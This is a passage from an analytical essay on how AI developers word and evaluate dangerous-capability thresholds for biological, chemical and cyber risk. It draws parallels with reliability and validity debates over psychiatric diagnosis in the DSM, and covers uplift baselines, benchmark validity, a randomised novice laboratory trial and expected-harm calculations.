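Uplift also needs a point of comparison. Thresholds collected by the Frontier Model Forum show that in May 2025 developers stated this comparison in different ways or left it out.

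| Company, May 2025 | Word for the amount of help | Who receives it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material" | Someone who is not a subject expert | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | "significantly" | People with basic science or engineering backgrounds | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | "significantly" | An actor with few resources | Not stated |
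| Microsoft (High) | "meaningful" | A medium-skilled actor, for example with a science or engineering education | Not stated |
| OpenAI (High) | "meaningful" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

Google DeepMind has since added a comparison with a world without generative AI.

Evaluators who use different baselines can reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Suppose that 10% of testers complete a task with the tools of 2021, 30% with everything publicly available today, and 35% with a new model. The model adds 25 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only five over today's, some of which are AI models. If every new model is only slightly better than the last, a company that always compares with current tools may never find a significant increase, however capable its models become. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "shifting goalpost",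 but it also warns that a fixed year may prove too inflexible as the world changes, and it leaves the choice open.

An ordinary word can also imply a baseline. According to Anterola and colleagues, OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds specify no comparison. The High threshold refers to removing "existing bottlenecks", but OpenAI does not say as of what date. If "existing" means at the time of evaluation, a bottleneck that an earlier model removed no longer counts, and the next model could be just as dangerous without meeting the threshold. OpenAI avoided this problem in its thresholds for AI self-improvement, which use 2024 as the baseline.

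Thresholds differ as much in whom the model helps as in the baseline. A biology graduate has a "basic" background under Anthropic's text and could be a "novice" under OpenAI's, but is closer to Microsoft's medium-skilled actor. Only Microsoft's Critical level covers low-skilled actors. A company could test its model with such graduates and find that it had crossed one developer's threshold, but learn little about how much the model would help someone who had never studied science.

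### One threshold before and after rewording

Anthropic has tried to fix several of these faults in one of its thresholds, which covers help with novel chemical and biological weapons. It revised the text on May 26, 2026, in version 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, to "better track the threat model of concern". The revised wording, as it stands in version 3.4, differs from the version 3.0 wording in almost every clause.

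| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Still open to judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of help | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | How good and how reliable the substitute must be |
| Who receives it | Threat actors, for example moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | How closely a team must match the example |
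| Comparison | Not stated | A world with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023 | What the team would have achieved in that world |
| Expertise replaced | Not stated | One of a small number of world-leading specialists, for example hundreds | Who counts as one |
| What the team does | Creates or obtains weapons and deploys them | Completes the whole process from design to deployment | Which stages are relevant in a given case |
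| Novelty | Only in the heading | In the definition | How different from known weapons is enough |
| Scale of harm | Potentially "far beyond" COVID-19 | Potentially comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Whether to count deaths, economic damage or both |

The best change is to the first row. Evaluators no longer have to decide how much help is significant. They can ask whether a particular kind of team would still need to recruit a leading specialist if it had the model. Two evaluators who disagree can now say what they disagree about, for instance whether the model's advice is reliable enough to replace the specialist's. The new version also states a baseline and gives a much fuller picture of the team. (Some of these changes may have made the threshold easier or harder to reach, which is a separate matter from whether they made it clearer.)

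The revision also made the evidence harder to obtain. No one can observe what the team would have achieved with only the AI models of 2023, and a company can hardly ask real specialists and teams to carry out the process for comparison. Evaluators will have to infer the answer from safer, partial tests. They may agree more often about what the threshold means without agreeing more often about whether a model has crossed it.

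Anthropic's revised wording also gives the team's budget, the 2023 baseline and the figure of hundreds only as examples, so an evaluator could use other values without contradicting the text. It refers to expertise that is "currently" the main barrier to such weapons, but compares the team's prospects with those in a world that has the AI of 2023. If AI models have already made that expertise less scarce, an evaluator who goes by "currently" could conclude that the threshold no longer applies, while one who uses the 2023 baseline could conclude that a model has crossed it.

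Anthropic did not make the same fixes to its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, which still relies on the words "significantly help". The May 2025 threshold compared the help with the online resources available in 2023 and assumed that attackers had funding and up to a year, but neither 2026 version of the threshold includes these details. Evaluators may still use them, but outsiders can no longer tell from the threshold what the help should be compared with.

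## Can evaluators agree and still measure the wrong thing?

Anthropic's new wording for its threshold on novel weapons made the question clearer but harder to answer. A developer could instead tie a threshold to something anyone can check, such as a test score. Evaluators would then agree nearly every time, but what they measured might have little to do with the danger. Critics of DSM-III thought at least one of its diagnoses had this problem.

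### How low agreement limits validity

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how strictly low reliability limits validity. The correlation between two measures can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they show no such tendency.

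Major depression had a kappa of 0.28 in the DSM-5 trials. If we treat kappa as a reliability, 28% of the variation in diagnoses comes from something stable about the patients and the rest is noise. Even with a blood test that never erred, the correlation between diagnosis and test could be at most √0.28, or 0.53, because the noise would match the test only by chance. If the test's own reliability were 0.70, the maximum would be √(0.28 × 0.70), or 0.44. A scientist could therefore test a correct theory of depression on diagnosed patients and find only a weak correlation.

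The same limit applies to AI evaluators. The hypothetical pair who each judge 92% of models correctly, when 10% of models are truly over the threshold, have an expected kappa of 0.46. Its square root, 0.68, is also the correlation between either evaluator's verdicts and the truth. The pair reach the limit because their errors are all random and independent.

Adding judges raises the ceiling, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If four clinicians, each with a reliability of 0.28, examined every patient, their average verdict would have a reliability of 0.61 and a ceiling of 0.78.

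These calculations assume that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If one clinician both makes the diagnosis and fills in the yardstick, one mistaken impression can bias both in the same direction, and the correlation can rise above the ceiling. The calculations also assume that kappa is a fair substitute for reliability in Spearman's sense, which is roughly true when both judges say yes equally often. Finally, the figure of 0.28 is an estimate. Its 95% interval, from 0.20 to 0.35, puts the ceiling against a perfect yardstick between 0.45 and 0.59.

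The formula gives only the maximum validity for a given reliability. Evaluators who make the same mistakes still agree with each other, so their verdicts can have a reliability of 1 and a validity of 0.

### Counting acts instead of judging character

DSM-II described people with an antisocial personality as selfish, callous, impulsive and unable to feel guilt. Clinicians had to infer most of this from an interview. DSM-III replaced the description with lists of acts. To be diagnosed, a patient needed at least three of twelve kinds of misconduct before the age of 15, such as truancy, theft or running away, and at least four of nine kinds of behaviour since 18, such as failing to keep a job, ignoring debts or getting into fights.

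In *The Reliability of Axis II of DSM-III* (1982), Mellsop and colleagues in New Zealand tested how well clinicians agreed on the manual's new personality disorders. Agreement was highest for antisocial personality disorder, with a kappa of 0.49. It was close to zero for schizoid personality disorder, which clinicians still had to judge largely from a patient's coldness and indifference.

The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare thought DSM-III had given up too much to get clinicians to agree. Hare studied psychopathy, a pattern of superficial charm, manipulation and lack of empathy or remorse. In *Psychopathy and Antisocial Personality Disorder* (1996), he argued that DSM-III's diagnosis of antisocial personality disorder claimed to cover this pattern but left out the traits that define it. Many offenders have the history of antisocial behavior that the diagnosis requires without having the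 personality. According to Hare, the disorder is two or three times as common as psychopathy in prisons and forensic hospitals. Suppose that 60 of 100 prisoners have the diagnosis and 25 are psychopaths, of whom 24 also have the diagnosis. A prisoner with the diagnosis then has a 40% chance of being a psychopath, compared with 25% for prisoners in general. If two clinicians used the diagnosis to identify psychopaths, they could agree about all 60 prisoners and be wrong about 36 of them.

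Hare also denied that psychiatrists had to choose between agreeing with each other and assessing personality traits. His Psychopathy Checklist has 20 items, many of them traits. Trained raters score them from a long interview and the person's records, and in research settings they usually agree closely. Hare reported that when the American Psychiatric Association tested alternative criteria for DSM-IV, most of the trait items were about as reliable as the behavioural ones.

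The best defence of the DSM-III criteria is the research behind them. In *Deviant Children Grown Up* (1966), the sociologist Lee Robins followed more than 500 former patients of a child guidance clinic into middle age. Adults with a serious antisocial pattern had almost always misbehaved as children, and the more kinds of misconduct a child had shown, the greater the risk. The listed acts therefore predicted how people's lives would go, which is a form of validity. A skilled manipulator can also fake remorse in an interview more easily than a steady work history. Most clinicians also lack the time and files that Hare's checklist requires.

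Robins's evidence supports the criteria for identifying people who persistently break rules, but Hare's criticism is strong if the aim was to identify a type of personality. The American Psychiatric Association has partly addressed that criticism. DSM-III-R added lack of remorse to the adult list, and DSM-5 includes, in a section for further study, an alternative model with traits such as callousness. The main criteria still mostly describe behaviour.

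### How psychiatrists test a diagnosis

In 1970, Eli Robins and Samuel Guze, psychiatrists in the St. Louis group that later produced the Feighner criteria, set out how to check whether a diagnosis is valid. *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* lists five kinds of evidence:

- a clear clinical description
- laboratory findings, including psychological tests
- rules that separate the disorder from others
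- follow-up studies, to see whether patients with the same diagnosis fare alike
- family studies, to see whether the disorder runs in families

Robins and Guze tried the method on schizophrenia. They concluded from follow-up and family studies that patients who recovered well had a different illness, not a mild form of schizophrenia. Clinicians might have agreed perfectly about the broader diagnosis without noticing that it combined two illnesses.

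A definition can pass a follow-up check too easily. DSM-III required six months of illness for a diagnosis of schizophrenia, which excluded many people who would recover quickly. Follow-up studies would then find that patients with schizophrenia tend to stay ill, partly because the criteria had selected for lasting illness.

Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky proposed a stricter test in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (2003). Under it, a diagnosis is valid only if researchers have found a natural gap between it and its neighbours, with few people in between, or a distinct underlying abnormality, such as a faulty chromosome. Few psychiatric diagnoses had met this standard. Many were still useful because they gave clinicians information about the likely outcome of a patient's illness, its response to treatment or its possible causes. Unlike validity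 in this sense, usefulness depends on who is using the diagnosis and for what purpose.

Other psychiatrists treat validity as a matter of degree, so part of this dispute is about what the word means. The distinction still helps with capability thresholds. Nobody has shown a natural gap between models that can help build a weapon and models that can't, but developers don't need one to use a threshold to decide when to add protection. The threshold does need to predict which models would cause harm without that protection.

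On April 29, 2013, about three weeks before DSM-5 appeared, Thomas Insel, director of the National Institute of Mental Health, criticized the DSM in *Transforming Diagnosis*. He wrote that the manual was reliable but lacked validity because it grouped patients by symptoms, which he compared to diagnosing heart patients by their type of chest pain. He said the institute, the main American funder of psychiatric research, would steer its research away from DSM categories. Two weeks later, Insel and the incoming president of the American Psychiatric Association softened the message in a joint statement that called the DSM the best guide then available for clinical diagnosis.

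Insel's alternative was the Research Domain Criteria, a framework the institute had begun developing in 2009. Researchers who use it start from functions such as response to threat, response to reward and working memory. They study these across diagnoses, using evidence that ranges from genes and brain circuits to behaviour and patients' own reports.

This approach has produced research findings but no replacement for the manual. One of the best known comes from *Identification of Distinct Psychosis Biotypes Using Brain-Based Biomarkers* (Clementz et al., 2016), which used brain and cognitive measures to sort people with psychosis into three groups. The groups cut across schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder and bipolar disorder, as one would expect if the DSM's boundaries were in the wrong places. Clinicians still diagnose by symptoms. In 2017, Insel told *Wired* that about $20 billion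 of research during his 13 years at the institute had not reduced suicides or hospital stays. That sum covered the institute's work in general, so his remark applies to much more than the new framework.

Spearman's ceiling also limited researchers who replaced symptoms with laboratory tasks. In *The Reliability Paradox* (2018), Hedge, Powell and Sumner tested people twice, three weeks apart, on standard tasks of attention and self-control, and reported reliabilities from 0 to 0.82. Psychologists had favoured many of these tasks because nearly everyone shows the expected effect. But that means people differ little from one another, so random error makes up a larger share of the differences between their scores. AI tests have the same problem once every leading model does well on them.

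### Counting operations

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is about as reliable as a measure can be, because two people with the same records will get almost the same answer. For common designs, engineers multiply the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of training tokens (pieces of text), then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

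Lawmakers have used the number of operations in a model's training as a threshold. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers developers of models above 10²⁶.

The count of training operations is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with an interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, developers could match a model at the European threshold two years later with an eighth of the compute. The count also leaves out what a model gains from working longer on each question, and a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a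 large general one.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve closer study, because developers can calculate it before training begins and outsiders can check it. Heim and Koessler don't propose setting safeguards by compute alone. In Kendell and Jablensky's terms, compute can be useful without being a valid measure of danger. The filter fails only when a small model is dangerous, but that failure is serious because nobody may examine the model at all.

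### What benchmarks measure

Tests of what a model can do should indicate danger better than a count of operations does. Most use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark designers support their claims about what their benchmarks measure. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences held between 2018 and 2024.

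Scoring was usually consistent, because 81.3% of the benchmarks based at least part of the score on an exact match with the correct answer, and a computer marks the same answer the same way every time. But only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers intended. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions only from data that was easy to obtain. Only 16.0% of the articles reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare results.

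Test designers often had no settled idea of what they wanted to measure. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but Bean and colleagues judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. A test that looks sound can also mislead. In their example, questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

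The reviewers themselves agreed only moderately. Two people independently reviewed 46 of the articles, and their mean kappa across 30 questions was 0.524, using a version of kappa that bases chance agreement on the number of possible answers. Judging validity evidently takes more interpretation than marking a test. The review also covered academic benchmarks rather than companies' own tests for dangerous capabilities, so its percentages don't apply directly to those tests.

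Anthropic's biology tests show a similar problem. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports automated tests related to known biological weapons and gives the score at which Anthropic considers each result notable.

| Test | Notable score | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 (the experts' average) | 0.58 |
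| Designing DNA that evades screening | All criteria for all 10 pathogens, by at least one method | 1 of 10 |

The model passed three of the four tests, and on the virology questions it scored more than twice the experts' average. Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether such a model crosses the threshold for known weapons, and concluded from the tests only that it may.

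Even the failed test is weak evidence. Anthropic plans to drop it because the company increasingly doubts that the results meaningfully indicate whether the designs would work. The automatic marking can reject approaches that might succeed and accept designs that would not function. A program could therefore apply the marking rules with perfect consistency and still get the biology wrong each time.

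Small differences between strong models can also reverse. Before Anthropic's recent update to the software for the virology questions, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Afterward, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic doesn't regard such gaps as meaningful. Both models still beat the experts' average, but the test can't show which of them would help an attacker more.

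### 153 novices in a laboratory

A better test of whether a model helps people is to give it to some and compare their results with those of people without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

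The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type widely used in research. The staff judging the results did not know which group each sample came from. Four of the 77 people with AI models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

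The trial had only nine successes in total, so it provided little evidence on its main question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and experienced forecasters, asked separately, had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

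Other results suggested that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. After seeing how few people completed the tasks, they devised an analysis that pooled them. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

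The trial showed a gap between models' benchmark scores and their usefulness in practice. Hong and colleagues had chosen models that did well on biology benchmarks, including the same virology questions that Anthropic uses, and had turned off the filters that block dangerous requests. Yet both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and novices may not know enough to catch such errors. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

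The trial also has validity problems. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project. They were also novices working alone, so the results are much more relevant to Anthropic's threshold for known weapons than to its threshold for novel ones, which concerns a well-funded team.

By the time the paper appeared on February 18, 2026, the models in the trial were out of date. Participants started with Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only late in the trial. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology models make fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the tasks participants struggled with. They also expect people to get better at using AI, and they warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate of the risk. The trial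 does not rule out that the models of late 2026 help novices much more.

### Anthropic's biological rulings

Anthropic's verdicts on novel weapons rely less on automated tests and more on experts' judgment. Its reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below the novel-weapons threshold resemble the personality traits in Hare's psychopathy checklist more than the acts DSM-III listed for antisocial personality disorder. Anthropic found that the model had few original ideas and poor strategic judgment, judged its own accuracy poorly, and made mistakes that take expertise to notice.

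These qualities matter for a model that is supposed to replace a leading specialist, but experts disagree about them. Three chemistry experts rated how much help Mythos 5.1 gave on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet rated a model at the level of a world-leading specialist. That agreement is more informative than any single score because the threshold is set at that level, but it comes from a small panel.

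In another exercise, PhD-level biologists worked with AI specialists on a plan to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The model may have made up for missing expertise, which is close to the threshold's criterion, or the graders may have been unable to see the difference. Anthropic accepts that the model largely closed the gap in this case but found that plant disease specialists were still modestly better at spotting technical problems.

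On September 22, 2026, Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having the capabilities in its threshold for known weapons but not those in its threshold for novel ones. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the novel-weapons threshold. The soundness of the decision therefore depends on the judgment that those weaknesses would stop a weapons team.

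Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9 and again ruled that the model did not cross the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz quotes the system card's results from two research exercises, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, almost 80% more than the 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. An evaluator who gave more weight to time saved could have been much more worried than one who gave more weight to feasibility.

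Mowshowitz agrees with the ruling but wants Anthropic to explain what higher score would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

Participants' opinions are weak evidence of how much AI helps. In the two exercises, participants answered 27 times out of 32 that the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Nobody attempted it without the model, so they could only imagine the comparison that Hong and colleagues made. In the novice trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

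Robins and Guze would have looked for follow-up evidence, such as whether models below the threshold prove harmless in use. Anthropic's precautions make that hard to learn. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets the model as Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, and organisations must apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2. If nobody builds a weapon with the model, it may have been incapable of helping, or the safeguards may have worked.

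## Where should the line fall on a continuous scale?

Even if a test measured danger perfectly, someone would still have to choose the score at which stronger safeguards begin. Psychiatrists make a similar choice with most diagnoses, because depression shades into ordinary unhappiness and alcoholism into ordinary drinking.

### Five symptoms and no natural break

The DSM sets the line for major depression at five symptoms. In *Dr. Robert Spitzer*, Carlat recalls asking Spitzer in 2007 how DSM-III settled on that number. Spitzer said that he and his colleagues had asked clinicians and researchers how many symptoms a patient ought to have before being diagnosed, and the consensus was five. When Carlat asked why not four or six, Spitzer replied that "four just seemed like not enough. And six seemed like too much." He added that even the field trials had not revealed a sharp dividing line.

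Kendler and Gardner (1998), in *Boundaries of Major Depression*, looked for a natural boundary in interviews with female twins in Virginia. For women with each number of symptoms, they examined the risk of having major depression over the next five years or so, and the risk that the woman's twin had ever had it. If five symptoms marked a natural boundary, the risk should rise much more between four and five than between three and four or between five and six.

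Risk did not jump at the DSM's threshold of five symptoms. Women with three or four symptoms had a significantly higher risk than women with no depressive syndrome, and the risk generally kept rising as symptoms were added. A straight line fitted the results on both measures, and adding a break at any point did not significantly improve the fit. Episodes of 5 to 13 days, too short to meet the DSM's two-week rule, also predicted later depression, slightly more strongly than episodes of two weeks to two months. The only break was between moderate and severe impairment, where the DSM has no line, and it appeared on just one of the two measures.

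Kendler and Gardner concluded that major depression may be "a diagnostic convention imposed on a continuum". Their sample included no men, and they acknowledged that faulty memories could have blurred a real boundary. They also traced the DSM's conventions for depression largely to the St. Louis criteria and the Research Diagnostic Criteria, so Spitzer's colleagues had earlier rules to draw on when they chose a number, though committees had written those rules too.

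A line set by convention can still be useful, but people who disagree about whether to require four symptoms or five can't settle the matter by appealing to the convention, and have to argue about what the line is for.

### Keeping or cutting the number of cases

DSM-IV had two alcohol diagnoses, abuse (at least one of four criteria) and dependence (at least three of seven). A drinker who met two dependence criteria and no abuse criterion had no diagnosis. DSM-5 merged the two lists into alcohol use disorder, dropped legal problems and added craving, which made eleven criteria. *DSM-5 Criteria for Substance Use Disorders* (Hasin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) explains that the committee then looked for the cut-off that best reproduced the prevalence of the two old diagnoses combined, which was two criteria out of eleven.

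This approach spares clinics and statisticians a sudden change in the number of patients, but it keeps any flaws in the old line. It also works only for populations like those used to set the cut-off. *Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 criteria for alcohol use disorders* found that, among 304 heavy drinkers in primary care for American veterans, 73.3% had a disorder under DSM-IV and 85.9% under DSM-5.

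Another way to move a line is to add a condition. According to *Setting Boundaries for Psychiatric Disorders*, DSM-IV added a clinical significance requirement to nearly half of its categories. Two large surveys had found that 28% and 30% of American adults had a mental or substance use disorder in a given year, which some epidemiologists thought implausibly high. *Revised prevalence estimates of mental disorders in the United States* (Narrow et al., 2002) reanalyzed the survey answers and counted a disorder only if people said that the symptoms interfered with their lives, or that they had told a professional about them or taken medication for them. Among adults under 55, this cut the rate of "any disorder" by 17% in one survey and 32% in the other.

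The revised national estimate was 18.5%, but clinical significance accounts for only part of the fall. It reduced the first survey's 28% by 17%, to about 23%, and the second survey's 30% by 32%, to about 20%. The published figure is lower partly because Narrow and colleagues used the lower of the two surveys' estimates for each disorder.

According to PsychiatryOnline, Jerome Wakefield and Spitzer objected that the new figure measured the need for treatment, not the presence of a disorder. They had a point, because seeing a doctor depends partly on being able to afford one. Narrow and colleagues could reply that the people they still counted had more disability and suicidal behaviour, and that health services need to know about treatment to plan their budgets. The two sides wanted the line for different purposes, and AI developers face a similar choice between thresholds for capability and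 thresholds for harm.

### Setting the line by the cost of mistakes

The psychologist Stephen Finn proposed a more principled approach in *Base Rates, Utilities, and DSM-III* (1982). He criticised DSM-III's fixed rules because they did not account for how common a disorder was in a particular clinic or how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a probability p that a model is over the threshold. If the company adds safeguards, it risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. If it does nothing, it risks a miss, with an expected cost of p × C_miss. Adding safeguards is the cheaper choice when

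p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

Only the ratio of the two costs matters.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times | 9.1% |
| 50 times | 2.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 50, the line is 1/51, or about 2%, and an answer of "under 50%" is almost useless. If one evaluator puts the probability at 49%, the expected harm is 24.5 units from doing nothing and 0.51 from adding safeguards. If another puts it at 1%, the expected harm is 0.5 units from doing nothing and 0.99 from adding safeguards. The first evaluator's company should add safeguards and the second's should not, yet both evaluators would have ticked the lowest box in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6.

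The base rate of dangerous models changes what a test result means. Imagine a test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. If one model in ten of this generation is dangerous, a model that passes still has a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, which is below the 2% line. If three in ten are dangerous, that chance rises to 4.5%, and the company should still add safeguards. A fixed passing score on the same test therefore becomes less safe as models improve. *Diagnostic Efficiency and DSM-III* similarly argued for adjusting the psychiatric manual's cut-offs to base rates and to the value of each outcome.

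The rule has practical weaknesses. Few people can reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and an evaluator who knows where the line is may adjust the estimate to get the result they prefer. At a line of 2%, a company will also spend heavily on safeguards for models that are probably harmless. The formula also holds only if safeguards prevent the whole loss. If they would prevent only half of it, the line rises from 2% to 3.8%.

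Still, the rule separates two questions that most thresholds combine. Evaluators can estimate the probability, and someone else can decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If two evaluators then disagree about whether to act, they can find out whether they disagree about the model or about the stakes.

### From expected harm to a line for cyberattacks

Aviation regulators limit the risk itself, for example the chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. They can do this because they have long records and well-understood failures. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds because they lack such data. Anterola and colleagues try to connect risk to capability thresholds by estimating the harm a model would add and using that estimate to help decide where a threshold should go.

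For each type of attack, expected harm is the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm done by a success. The harm that AI adds is the total with the model minus the total without it. This difference is then multiplied by an exposure factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access, 2 for freely downloadable weights, and a small fraction for access limited to vetted customers.

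Their baseline for cybercrime is $500 billion of harm a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which they divide among ten types of attack. Ransomware against large companies accounts for $100 billion, based on 50,000 attempts, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success. They assume that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add 5,000 attempts, and that 60% of these would succeed. The 60% comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 runs. The added harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

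The method calls for subtracting a baseline, but the calculation has none to subtract because it counts only the extra attempts. This is consistent with the method only if the model doesn't help existing attackers. If their success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm from this type of attack would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

Across all ten types, public access adds $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53.

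| How the company releases the model | Baseline $100 billion | Baseline $500 billion | Baseline $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
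| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

To get below $1 billion, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. This target is more useful than "sufficient safeguards" because an auditor could in principle check it by measuring how often criminals pass the identity checks or get around the filters.

### How much do the guesses matter?

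Anterola and colleagues openly say that most of their inputs are guesses. They chose the baseline figures for the ten types of attack so that they would total $500 billion, and they have no measurements to support the exposure factors. They also leave out how AI helps defenders.

The result for public access holds even if any one of these guesses is badly wrong. The total stays above $1 billion with the lowest baseline, and is still $18.25 billion if defenders cancel out all the added harm from phishing, common malware and other high-volume crime. The 60% success rate is also in doubt, because the same paper has another estimate of only 8.4%, made by multiplying the chances of success at each phase of an attack. Using that figure lowers the total to about $52 billion.

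But errors in the inputs multiply, so making all three of these changes at once reduces the added harm to about $0.55 billion, and the verdict changes. If three inputs were each about four times too high, correcting them would reduce the estimate from $67.9 billion to $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues have not yet run the simulations that would show how likely such combinations are.

The guesses matter much more for vetted customers. The central estimate for them is $0.32 billion, so an exposure factor about three times too low would reverse the conclusion. Companies often have to decide whether to offer a strong model to vetted customers, and they can't yet rely on this calculation to make that decision.

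The more serious problem is that the $1 billion line doesn't separate dangerous models from weaker ones. By the same calculation, a model that never completes the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion a year, almost all of it from high-volume crime. The law's $1 billion also refers to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is the total for a year of mostly small crimes. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the legal figure only as a rough guide.

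A model would cross the proposed minimum threshold by completing the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget and a number of runs chosen in advance. No model before 2026 had completed the attack. The budget has to be fixed because the success rate keeps rising as a model gets more computing time.

Requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero is meant to stop a single lucky run from deciding the result. It has no effect, because the type of interval used has a lower end above zero whenever there is at least one success. With one success in ten runs, the lower end is 0.25%. A model whose true success rate is 5% would cross the line in 40% of ten-run tests, so two careful evaluators could easily get different answers. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5% would be stricter, since it would take three successes in ten.

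"Meaningful uplift" is still not a better threshold, because a company that uses the phrase must also guess how many people would try an attack and how often they would succeed, but doesn't write the guesses down. Anterola and colleagues show every number in their calculation, so critics can find its weak points. Jackson and colleagues propose showing the uncertainty with Bayesian networks, which link the causes of a harm by probabilities. New evidence about one cause, such as how convincing AI-written phishing emails are, then changes the overall estimate.

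### No number for biology, and a borrowed one for AI research

The same method does not produce a number for biological weapons. Cybercrime is common enough that researchers can correct a bad estimate, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is almost no record of how often people try, how often they succeed or how much harm follows. Anterola and colleagues can describe the stages an attacker would have to complete, but not how likely the attacker would be to succeed at each one.

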